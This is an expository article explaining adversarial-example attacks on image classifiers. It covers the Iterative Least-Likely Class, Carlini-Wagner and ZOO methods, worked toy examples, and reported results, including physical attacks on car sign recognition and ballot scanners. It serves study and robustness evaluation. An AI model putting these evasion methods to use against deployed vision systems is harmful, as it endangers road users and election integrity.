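# The Iterative Least-Likely Class, Carlini and Wagner, and Zeroth Order Optimization attacks on neural classifiers

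## Adversarial examples, and what an attacker can see of a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could arbitrarily alter the label a deep neural network gave it. Before then, spammers were adding characters to their emails to get past learned filters, as Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) recount in *Adversarial Examples*, their survey of attacks and defences.

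Random noise is much less effective than changes chosen to mislead the classifier. Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy on handwritten digits to zero with chosen changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet 51 percent of them still received the correct label.

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) proposed the Iterative Least-Likely Class method, a quick attack that keeps changes to the input within a fixed limit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced slower attacks, known as C and W, that search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) adapted C and W for an attacker who cannot look inside the model. ZOO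 stands for Zeroth Order Optimization, which uses only a function's values and not its derivatives.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one brightness value per pixel and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 scales the values to between 0 and 1, and a valid image is one whose values all lie in that range.

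The network takes this list, x, and computes one raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits. A last function, the softmax, turns the logits Z into probabilities that sum to 1:

probability of class k = exp(Z_k) / (exp(Z_1) + exp(Z_2) + … + exp(Z_m))

where m is the number of classes. The classifier returns the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

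A classifier with two pixels and three classes is small enough to work through by hand. Call the pixel values x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and let the logits be:

- A = 4·x1
- B = 2·x2 − 0.5
- C = 2 − 4·x1

For the image (0.5, 0.5) the logits are 2, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 1.65 and 1, which sum to 10.04, so the probabilities are about 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The classifier predicts A, and C is the least likely class.

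Real classifiers do the same thing with far more numbers. Most of the experiments on the three attacks use one of three image collections:

- MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 784 pixels each, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes.
- ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and the standard classification task on it has 1,000 classes.

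All three groups of researchers attacked the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. It takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 268,203 values. According to *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), its highest-scoring class was wrong for 21.2 percent of test images, and the correct class was missing from its top five for 5.6 percent.

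### The gradient with respect to the input

An attacker needs a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a chosen class, so a higher probability means a lower loss. For the two-pixel image above, class A has a probability of about 0.74 and a loss of about 0.31, while the loss for class C is about 2.31.

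The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases and the others stay fixed. Developers train a network by computing a similar gradient for its weights and adjusting them to lower the loss, while an attacker adjusts the image and leaves the weights unchanged. Backpropagation computes both gradients, and one backward pass yields the entries for every pixel value.

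In the two-pixel classifier, the gradient of the loss for class A at (0.5, 0.5) is about (−1.45, 0.33). Raising x1 by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.015, and raising x2 by the same amount increases it by about 0.003. An attacker who wants to move the classifier away from A would therefore darken the first pixel and brighten the second.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that imperceptible changes can fool a classifier because their effects add up over many inputs. Suppose a model multiplies each of n values by a weight and adds up the results, and that the weights have an average magnitude of m. If every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by ε·m·n. With 10,000 values and weights of magnitude 0.01, changing each value by 0.01 shifts the output by 1. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow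 and colleagues hypothesized that they behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists several rival explanations and treats the cause as an open question, but the attacks work whichever explanation is right.

### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation is the difference between the changed input and the original, and its distortion is its size under a stated distance. Three distances are in common use. Take a greyscale image of four pixels and the perturbation (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0):

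- The L0 distance is the number of pixels changed, here 2.
- The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, here √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel value, here 0.4.

L∞ and L2 distances can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Raising all 268,203 values of an Inception v3 input by 1/255 gives an L∞ distance of about 0.004 and an L2 distance of about 2.03, while changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 by either measure. A distortion figure therefore can't be interpreted without its distance measure and pixel scale, since both distances are 255 times larger on a 0 to 255 scale than on a 0 to 1 scale.

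For L0, Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once if any of its three values differs. Counting each value separately could give a number up to three times as high. They note that none of these distances matches human perception perfectly and decline to say which is best.

### Two forms of the problem

An attacker tries to find a valid image, close to the original, that the classifier mislabels. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Researchers pose the problem in two forms, which *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) calls FixedBudget and MinNorm.

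In the fixed-budget form, the attacker sets a limit on the change in advance and then makes the error as large as possible within it. The limit is the budget ε, here the largest L∞ change allowed. With J for the cross-entropy loss, δ for the perturbation and y for the correct class, the untargeted version is:

maximise J(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

For a targeted attack on class t, the attacker minimises J(x + δ, t) under the same two conditions. The Iterative Least-Likely Class attack does this with t set to the class that the model gives the lowest probability for the original image.

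The smallest-change form turns the problem around. The attacker insists on the wrong label and makes the change as small as possible:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the classifier returning t for x + δ and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem this way in 2013, using the L2 distance. C and W does the same, as does ZOO, which uses the C and W objective for L2. Solving the problem exactly for a deep network is very hard, so these attacks replace the condition on the label with a penalty. They minimise the distortion plus a constant times a loss that stays high until the target class has the highest score. In C and W, this loss includes a margin, κ, which is the lead in logits that the target class must reach before the loss stops falling. At κ = 0, the target class only has to tie with the best other class. A larger κ produces a more confident mistake but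 requires a larger change.

Both forms involve that trade-off. Cinà and colleagues describe the attacker as having two conflicting objectives, a confident misclassification and a small perturbation. A fixed-budget attack will usually use its whole budget to raise the error, even where half would have been enough. A smallest-change attack tends to stop just past the point where the label changes.

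Researchers normally report a fixed-budget attack by its success rate at one ε, and a smallest-change attack by its mean or median distortion. Suppose a smallest-change attack on five images finds L∞ distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08. The median is 0.03. At a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, the attack succeeds on three of the five images, so the robust accuracy (the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack) is 40 percent. A reader can compute the robust accuracy at any budget from the list of distances, but can't recover the distances from the success rate at a single budget.

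The choice of the budget ε matters when a tester compares defences, because a model that holds up better at one budget can do worse at another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that moving ε away from the usual reference value shifted all ten of their ImageNet models by at least two places in the L∞ ranking. They also point out that the distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the true smallest distance to an adversarial example, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

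### The fast gradient sign and basic iterative methods

The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J(x, y)), where sign is +1 for a positive entry and −1 for a negative one. For a linear model with two classes, no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss more. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate of one such model, which separated 3s from 7s, from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. For a deep network the step only approximates the best perturbation, because the gradient may differ away from the original image. The basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. It also clips the image after each step, pulling back any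 value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid range. On the 0 to 255 scale, they set α to 1 and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25·ε steps, which makes 20 steps for ε = 16. The Iterative Least-Likely Class attack uses the same loop, but each step lowers the loss for the least likely class instead of raising the loss for the true class. Projected gradient descent, a later and stronger attack of the same kind, also works within a fixed budget.

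None of these methods guarantees a misclassification, as Kurakin and colleagues stress, and the two-pixel classifier shows why. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the fast gradient sign method lowers x1 and raises x2 by the same amount:

| Budget ε | New image | Logits A, B, C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.6) | 1.6, 0.7, 0.4 | A |
| 0.2 | (0.3, 0.7) | 1.2, 0.9, 0.8 | A |
| 0.3 | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.8, 1.1, 1.2 | C |

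At 0.1 and 0.2, the loss for class A rises but the label stays the same. The attack fails because no perturbation with an L∞ distance below 0.25 changes the label. On a deep network, a tester can't be certain of this, because a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example.

The successful perturbation in the last row has an L2 distance of about 0.42, well above the minimum. Lowering x1 alone to just under 0.25 makes C overtake A, with an L2 distance of just over 0.25 and an L0 distance of 1. Reaching class B requires a larger change, since the nearest point where B ties with the other two classes is (0.25, 0.75), at an L2 distance of about 0.35. C is therefore closer to the original image than B despite being the least likely class, so a low probability does not by itself mean that a class is hard to reach.

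### What the attacker can see

The fast gradient sign method needs the gradient, and computing it by backpropagation requires the model's weights. Attacks that use the weights and gradients are called white-box attacks, and they include the Iterative Least-Likely Class and Carlini and Wagner attacks. Outside attackers seldom have such access, but Wiyatno and colleagues consider white-box tests important because they measure how a model performs in the worst case.

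A black-box attacker can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Each input sent and answer received is one query. In the two-pixel example, a query with (0.5, 0.5) might return the three probabilities 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, or only the label A. Score-based attacks such as ZOO need the probabilities. ZOO estimates the gradient from how they change between nearby inputs. *BlackboxBench* (2023) distinguishes score-based attacks from decision-based ones, which use only the label. A decision-based attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and gradually moves it closer to the original. Each query takes time and money, as *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes, so the number of queries matters as much to a black-box result as the success rate.

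Some attackers cannot query the model, which Chen and colleagues call the "no-box" case. They have to rely on transfer, which occurs when an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between two small MNIST networks. Examples made on the larger network caused errors on the smaller one 20.3 percent of the time, and examples made on the smaller network caused errors on the larger one 6.6 percent of the time. Random noise of greater size caused no errors on either. An attacker who can query the target can make transfer more likely by training a substitute model to imitate it and running a white-box attack on the substitute. Chen and colleagues designed ZOO to avoid the need for a substitute, since some examples always fail to transfer.

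Evaluators have to fix these conditions before they test robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a precise threat model that states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For example, "untargeted, white-box, L∞ distance at most 8/255" comes much closer to that standard than "robust to adversarial examples", which is too vague to meet it.

The survey by Yuan and colleagues organizes the field similarly. It assumes an attacker who can change the input to a finished model but cannot touch the model or its training data. It sorts attacks along several axes, and the four that matter most here are the attacker's knowledge, the target, the number of steps (one or many), and the limit on change. The last axis separates "optimized" perturbations (the smallest-change form), which the attack makes as small as it can, from "constraint" perturbations (the fixed-budget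 form), which only have to stay under a limit. The original papers place the three attacks as follows, although the survey's table puts the Kurakin attacks under neither kind of limit.

| Attack | Attacker's knowledge | Target | Steps | Limit on change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative Least-Likely Class | Weights and gradients | The least likely class | Many | Fixed L∞ budget |
| C and W | Weights and gradients | Any chosen class | Many | Smallest L0, L2 or L∞ change |
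| ZOO | Output probabilities only | Any chosen class, or any wrong class | Many | Smallest L2 change |

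## The Iterative Least-Likely Class attack, step by step

The Iterative Least-Likely Class attack adapts the basic iterative method to aim at one class. Kurakin and colleagues give this procedure:

1. Classify the original image x and find the class with the lowest probability. This class is the target, t, and it stays the same for the rest of the attack.
2. Compute the gradient of J(x′, t), the cross-entropy loss for the target class, at the current image x′. On the first pass, x′ is the original image.
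3. Move each pixel value by a step α against the sign of its gradient entry. A value goes down if its entry is positive and up if its entry is negative.
4. Clip the result, so that no value lies more than ε from the original or outside the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and return the final image.

As a formula, each pass replaces x′ with:

clip(x′ − α·sign(∇J(x′, t)))

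Because of the minus sign, each step lowers the target class's loss and raises its probability. The original paper uses α for the step size and ε for the budget, but the survey by Yuan and colleagues uses ε for both.

The clip gives every pixel value its own allowed range. With ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, a value of 100 can end anywhere between 84 and 116, and a value of 250 anywhere between 234 and 255.

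The attack uses the same settings as the basic iterative method, with α = 1 and 20 steps at ε = 16, so a value that always moves in one direction reaches the edge of its range with four steps to spare. Kurakin and colleagues chose the number of steps heuristically, to let values reach the edge while keeping the amount of computation manageable. Not every value ends at the edge, because a gradient entry can change sign and reverse the value's direction.

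Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so at ε = 16 the attack takes about 20 times as much computation as the fast gradient sign method. If it fails, a tester can run it for more steps. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that iterative methods typically do more harm with more steps. Repeating the attack with the same settings doesn't help, because it has no random element and returns the same image.

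### Why the least likely class

Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar, including several breeds of sled dog. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, so it may only change the prediction from one breed to another. Kurakin and colleagues wanted more interesting mistakes, so they targeted the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. For a well-trained model, this class is usually very different from the true one, and a successful attack might make the model label a dog as an airplane. They considered untargeted attacks sufficient for MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose few classes are all distinct.

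The rule also removes the need to pick a target for each image or supply its true label. But the attack tries only one of the 999 wrong classes. If it fails, targeting another class may still succeed within the same budget.

### The attack on the two-pixel classifier

The two-pixel classifier from the previous section, where C is the least likely class for the image (0.5, 0.5), shows each step in numbers. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the attack runs as follows:

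| Step | Image | Logits A, B, C | Probability of C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.5) | 2, 0.5, 0 | 0.10 | A |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.4) | 1.6, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.19 | A |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.3) | 1.2, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.33 | A |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.8, −0.1, 1.2 | 0.51 | C |

At the start, the gradient of the loss for C is about (6.55, 0.33). Both entries are positive, so both pixels get darker, and the signs stay the same at every later step. A fourth step would take the image to (0.1, 0.1), and the clip would return it to (0.2, 0.2).

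The second pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient entry starts out about 20 times smaller. This makes the L2 distance about 0.42. If the second pixel had stayed at 0.5, C would still have been the most likely class, with a probability of 0.46, and the L2 distance would have been 0.3. The L∞ distance is 0.3 either way, so an attacker with a fixed L∞ budget has no reason to leave the second pixel unchanged. On an Inception v3 input, moving all 268,203 values by 16/255 produces an L2 distance of about 32, so the attack is poorly suited to finding changes with a small L2 distance.

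Aiming at a class gives C a larger lead here. With the same budget, the fast gradient sign method moved the image to (0.2, 0.8), where C's logit was only 0.1 above B's. The least-likely class attack darkens the second pixel instead, which lowers B, and C's logit ends 0.4 above that of the next-highest class, A.

### Accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet images

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, at budgets from 2 to 128 on the 0 to 255 scale. They measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring class is correct, and top-5 accuracy, the share whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring.

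The fast gradient sign method halved top-1 accuracy at the smallest values of ε, but accuracy then fell little further until ε = 32. It dropped to almost zero only as ε approached 128, where the noise made the images unrecognisable even to people. The least-likely class attack caused the classifier to mislabel most images at fairly small values of ε. The researchers limited their later experiments to ε ≤ 16, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all.

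Their follow-up paper gives exact figures for another Inception v3 with ordinary training. Its top-1 accuracy on unmodified images was about 78 percent, and under attack it fell to these percentages:

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Basic iterative method | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Iterative Least-Likely Class | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

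The attack brings accuracy close to zero only by combining repeated steps with the least likely class as the target. Allowing a larger perturbation doesn't make a single large step towards that class more effective. It also does little for the basic iterative method, even though that method takes as many steps as the least-likely class attack. The one-step version can also be used to generate examples for adversarial training.

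The advantage is smaller for top-5 accuracy, and it disappears at ε = 2, where the correct class stayed in the top five for 49.3 percent of images under the least-likely class attack and 43.1 percent under the basic iterative method. This is probably because the basic method directly lowers the true class's score, while the least-likely class attack raises another class's score and can leave the true class in second place. At ε = 16, the figures were 4.4 percent for the least-likely class attack and 28.8 percent for the basic method.

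In all these results, an attack counts as successful whenever the true class is no longer ranked first, even if the target class isn't ranked first either. A tester who cares about targeted attacks has to record separately how often the target class ranks first.

### The print-and-photograph test

In the experiments above, the attacker passes exact pixel values to the model. A camera-based system receives a photograph, and Kurakin and colleagues wanted to know whether adversarial examples would still fool a model after being photographed. They printed pairs of clean and adversarial images on an office printer at 600 dots per inch, photographed the pages with a Nexus 5X phone, and ran the photographed images through Inception v3. Codes in the corners of each page let software find the images, correct the perspective and crop them to their original size. The researchers discarded photographs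 in which the software couldn't find a corner, typically losing 3 to 6 percent of the images.

They took the photographs by hand without carefully controlling the lighting, angle or distance, so that the conditions would vary. The variation was modest, since they worked in normal indoor light and pointed the camera roughly straight at the page.

For each attack and budget, they ran two versions of the test with 102 images each. In the average case, they chose the images at random. In the prefiltered case, they kept only images that the model classified correctly when clean and, after the attack, assigned to a wrong class with a probability of at least 0.8, with the true class outside the top five. This case represents an attacker who tries many images on a computer and prints only the most convincing successes.

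Their main measure was the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that stop working after a transformation such as printing and photographing:

destruction rate = (examples that worked, but that the model classifies correctly after the transformation) / (examples that worked)

An example "worked" if the model classified the clean image correctly and the adversarial image incorrectly, both in digital form. Suppose a model classifies eight of ten clean images correctly and an attack fools it on six of those eight. If the model classifies two of those six adversarial images correctly after they are photographed, the destruction rate is 2/6, or 33 percent.

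At ε = 16, the top-1 results in percent were:

| Attack | Accuracy on digital adversarial images | Accuracy on photographs of adversarial images | Accuracy on photographs of clean images | Destruction rate, average case | Destruction rate, prefiltered case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3 | 36.4 | 79.8 | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| Basic iterative | 28.4 | 49.0 | 72.9 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| Iterative Least-Likely Class | 1.0 | 60.0 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 87.5 |

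The first three columns of figures are for the average case. Photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks by effectiveness. The least-likely class attack was by far the strongest on digital images but the weakest on photographs, while the fast gradient sign method lost almost none of its effectiveness.

The model misclassified 40 percent of the photographs of least-likely class examples, but it also misclassified 28.9 percent of the clean photographs. The attack therefore added only about 11 percentage points of error, compared with 43 for the fast gradient sign method. At ε = 4, the least-likely class attack added only one point.

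With about 100 images per test, a measured accuracy of 60 percent has a margin of error of nearly ten points. The gap between the two attacks is much too large to be chance, but smaller differences could be. For example, the least-likely class attack had a destruction rate of 90.3 percent at ε = 4 and 82.1 percent at ε = 2, but this difference doesn't show that the smaller perturbation survives better.

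Kurakin and colleagues explain the reversal by the kind of perturbation each method finds. Iterative methods make subtle adjustments that depend on exact combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy. The prefiltered results support this explanation. Selecting the most confident mistakes helped the fast gradient sign method, as expected, but raised the destruction rate for both iterative methods. The researchers suggest that iterative methods often reach very high confidence through adjustments too subtle to survive being photographed.

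In the follow-up paper, the researchers found a similar weakness when they changed the model instead of the image. They trained two copies of Inception v3 from different random starting weights and tested whether examples that fooled one copy also fooled the other. At ε = 16, 13 to 15 percent of the least-likely class examples did, compared with 41 to 46 percent for the basic iterative method and 56 to 58 percent for the fast gradient sign method. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods may overfit to the weights of one network, but they did not test this.

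### Blur, noise, JPEG and brightness

Printing and photographing an image alters it in several ways. To study such changes separately, Kurakin and colleagues applied simpler transformations by computer to adversarial versions of 1,000 images, again at ε = 16. When they changed brightness or contrast, the destruction rate stayed below 5 percent for the fast gradient sign and basic iterative methods, and below 20 percent for the least-likely class attack. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80 or 90 percent of the examples from iterative methods, but no transformation destroyed every example. The least-likely class examples were again the most fragile, and the fast gradient sign examples were the most robust.

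Blurring a picture can disrupt a perturbation much more than brightening it does. Suppose a perturbation alternates between +16 and −16 along a row of pixels. Brightening adds the same amount to every pixel and leaves the alternating pattern intact. A blur that replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours turns +16 into (−16 + 16 − 16)/3, or about −5, so the pattern shrinks to a third of its amplitude and reverses its sign. A perturbation that stays at +16 over a wide patch would pass through the same blur unchanged, except at its edges.

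These results give testers an easy preliminary check. If an adversarial example fails after mild blur or JPEG compression, it probably won't survive being printed and photographed either. Passing the check is weaker evidence that an example will survive, because the simulated changes leave out rotation, distance and printing errors.

### Optimising over transformations

Kurakin and colleagues made no attempt to help their examples survive the camera, and they expected attacks that modelled the physical process to do better. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced such an attack, called Expectation Over Transformation. Instead of making one exact image fool the model, the attacker looks for an image that fools it on average after random changes. With r for a random transformation and t for the target class, the attacker solves:

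maximise the average over r of [log P(t | r(x′)) − λ·distance(r(x′), r(x))]

The first term rewards a high probability for the target class after the transformation. The second penalises visible change, and the constant λ balances the two. Athalye and colleagues measured the distance in the LAB colour space, where Euclidean distance roughly matches perceived difference. At each step, the attacker draws a fresh batch of random transformations, computes the gradient through each, and uses the average gradient to update the image.

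For the two-pixel classifier, this robustness requires a larger perturbation. Lowering the first pixel from 0.5 to just under 0.25 produces label C, but brightening the image by 0.01 then restores label A. To keep label C under any brightening of up to 0.05, the attacker has to lower the first pixel to just under 0.2, which raises the L2 distance from about 0.25 to about 0.3. Athalye and colleagues also found in their experiments that robustness to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

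Their first test used 1,000 ImageNet images, Inception v3 and a random target class for each image. The transformations combined rotation of up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, shifts in position, small changes in brightness, and random noise. Over 1,000 new transformations per adversarial image, the model returned the target class 96.4 percent of the time on average and the correct class 0.9 percent of the time. It classified the original images correctly 70 percent of the time under the same transformations.

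The method also works for solid objects. The attacker changes the colours on the surface of a 3D model, and each random transformation renders the object from a new viewpoint. In simulation, the classifier chose the target class for an average of 83.4 percent of views across 200 combinations of object and target class.

Athalye and colleagues then added camera noise, stronger lighting changes and colour errors to the transformations, and 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball. They photographed each object 100 times from many viewpoints. Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle, the target class, in 82 photographs and as a turtle in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59 and correctly in 10. Two objects are too few to estimate a general success rate, but they show that a physical adversarial example can work from more than one camera angle.

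The attack isn't guaranteed to work for transformations outside the chosen range. It also has no fixed L∞ limit, and some of its perturbations are plainly visible, so its success rates aren't directly comparable with those of the least-likely class attack at ε = 16.

### Newer physical tests

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* revisited the 2016 experiment to test whether small budgets could work on paper. The 2024 study used six ImageNet images, 113 printouts, an office laser printer and an iPhone, with budgets of 2 to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. It tested the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, each with and without a straight-through estimator. The estimator lets an attacker include a distortion that has no usable gradient by treating the distortion's output as equal to its input in the backward pass. It consistently helped both attacks and in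 many cases reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero. Printing distortion was the main obstacle. Six images are a small sample, but the result suggests that the least-likely class attack failed on paper because of how it searched, not because ε ≤ 16 was too small.

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), an average of 99.34 percent of pixels differed between digital adversarial patches and their printed versions. An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker prints and sticks onto an object. It usually covers a small area but can change that area drastically.

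Two studies of scanned ballots confirm that digital results poorly predict how attacks rank on paper. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) found that attacks limited by L2 or L∞ distance worked best digitally. After printing and scanning, an attack limited by L1 distance, the sum of all the changes, worked best on three of the four models. The attacks whose perturbations best survived printing were not the more successful ones, which casts some doubt on the idea that an attack only has to preserve its digital pattern.

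*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) compared accuracy under attack before and after printing. For a white-box L∞ attack, accuracy rose by only 4 percentage points after printing, so the attack remained nearly as effective. For Square Attack, a black-box method, it rose by 39.6 points.

Viewing conditions matter just as much for patches. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each scene. The patches caused a modern image classifier to return the target class in 45.26 percent of the photographs. From less than a metre away, the rate was 62.57 percent at angles below 15 degrees and 0.19 percent at angles of 45 degrees or more. But between one and three metres, it was 66.89 percent at the same steep angles, so a success rate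 measured from one camera position can't be assumed to hold at others.

In computer reconstructions of 59 other scenes, patches made without optimising over transformations hardly worked from any viewpoint except the original. Most of the improvement came from training on rotation, scaling and perspective. Training only on blur, noise and JPEG compression barely helped, even though these changes destroyed most of the least-likely class examples in 2016.

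Complete products are harder to fool than single models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published patch attacks on the sign-recognition systems of four commercial car models. These systems have to locate a sign as well as classify it. The researchers made the patches on public models and relied on them transferring to the cars' systems. Of 30 combinations of attack, source model, car and sign, 28 never worked and two worked in all three runs, a success rate of 6.67 percent. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6 percent between research models.

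Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is one major factor. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed it if they had detected it for one second, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to fool the system throughout the approach. Memory can't be the full explanation, because both successful combinations hid a stop sign from a car that had this memory, while every attack failed on the one car without it.

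## The Carlini and Wagner attack for the smallest Euclidean change

On the two-pixel classifier, the least-likely class attack changed the input by an L2 distance of about 0.42, although just over 0.25 would have been enough. The L2 attack that Carlini and Wagner published in August 2016 searches for that smaller change. Their L0 and L∞ attacks reuse parts of the L2 attack.

### From a condition to a penalty

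The hard part of the smallest-change problem is the condition that the classifier returns the target class, t. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the label as it was, so the label gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the condition with a function f that is positive while the classifier returns some other class and drops to zero or below once it returns t. Ideally, f also falls steadily along the way. They add this penalty to the distance:

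minimise distance(x, x + δ) + c·f(x + δ), subject to every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The constant c sets how much extra distance a given drop in f is worth. At c = 0, the image never moves. At a very large c, the first steps follow the steepest decrease in f, regardless of distance, so the search can end far from the original. For some value of c, the new problem has the same best solution as the old one.

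Szegedy and colleagues had already used a sum of this kind in 2013, with the constant multiplying the distance and the cross-entropy loss as the penalty. Carlini and Wagner's main contribution was to test which penalty works best.

### Seven candidate penalties

In the formulas below, F_t and Z_t are the target class's probability and logit, and F_other and Z_other are the highest probability and logit among the other classes. The expression (v)⁺ is the larger of v and 0, and softplus(v) = log(1 + exp(v)) is a smooth version of it. The formulas are as Carlini and Wagner printed them, including apparent misprints in f1 and f5.

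Carlini and Wagner tested each penalty on 1,000 random MNIST instances. They targeted the easiest wrong class for each image (best case), a random wrong class (average case) and the hardest wrong class (worst case). Each cell gives the mean distortion of the successful attacks, followed by the success rate.

| Penalty | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 = −(cross-entropy loss for t) + 1 | 2.46, 100% | 4.35, 100% | 7.76, 100% |
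| f2 = (F_other − F_t)⁺ | 4.55, 80% | 3.22, 44% | 2.93, 18% |
| f3 = softplus(F_other − F_t) − log 2 | 4.54, 77% | 3.47, 44% | 3.09, 17% |
| f4 = (0.5 − F_t)⁺ | 5.01, 86% | 4.03, 55% | 3.55, 24% |
| f5 = −log(2·F_t − 2) | 1.97, 100% | 3.58, 100% | 6.42, 100% |
| f6 = (Z_other − Z_t)⁺ | 1.94, 100% | 3.47, 100% | 6.03, 100% |
| f7 = softplus(Z_other − Z_t) − log 2 | 1.96, 100% | 3.53, 100% | 6.20, 100% |

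These results use the tanh method of keeping pixels valid, explained later in this section. The penalties ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

The best penalty was f6, with f7 and f5 close behind. In the worst case, f2 succeeded in only 18 percent of attacks. Its mean distortion was less than half that of f6, but that mean covers only the successful attacks, which were probably the easiest ones.

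Of the four penalties that always succeeded, cross-entropy (f1) needed the largest changes. Carlini and Wagner call it the worst performer of all seven, which is a broader claim than their results support. The other three penalties, f2 to f4, often failed, and all use differences between probabilities or the distance of a probability from 0.5.

### Why one constant may not suit the whole search

Carlini and Wagner explain the differences by the size of the penalty's gradient. For a single c to work throughout the search, the distance and the penalty must stay roughly in balance. They moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial example, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that the target's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. A penalty on logits therefore has a fairly constant gradient. The target's probability instead stays near zero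 for most of the way and then rises steeply.

Carlini and Wagner report that f1 and f4 both have this problem. In their measurements, the gradient of f1 averaged about 2⁻²⁰ (one millionth) at the original image and 2⁻¹ (one half) at the closest adversarial example. The search can only start moving if c is large enough to make up for the tiny initial gradient. By the time the image nears the boundary, the same c is several hundred thousand times too large, and distance has almost no effect on the search. When they tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average constant for f4 was 10⁶.

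The two-pixel classifier reproduces the problem if its logits are multiplied by 10. The labels stay the same, but at (0.5, 0.5) the probability of class C falls from 0.10 to about 2 in a billion. The table gives the rate at which four penalties fall as the first pixel gets darker, with C as the target:

| Penalty | At the original image (0.5, 0.5) | At the boundary (0.25, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 − F_C, as in f4 | 0.0000002 | 20 |
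| log F_A, which falls as the true class becomes less likely | 0.00001 | 40 |
| −log F_C, the cross-entropy loss for the target | 80 | 40 |
| Z_A − Z_C, as in f6 | 80 | 80 |

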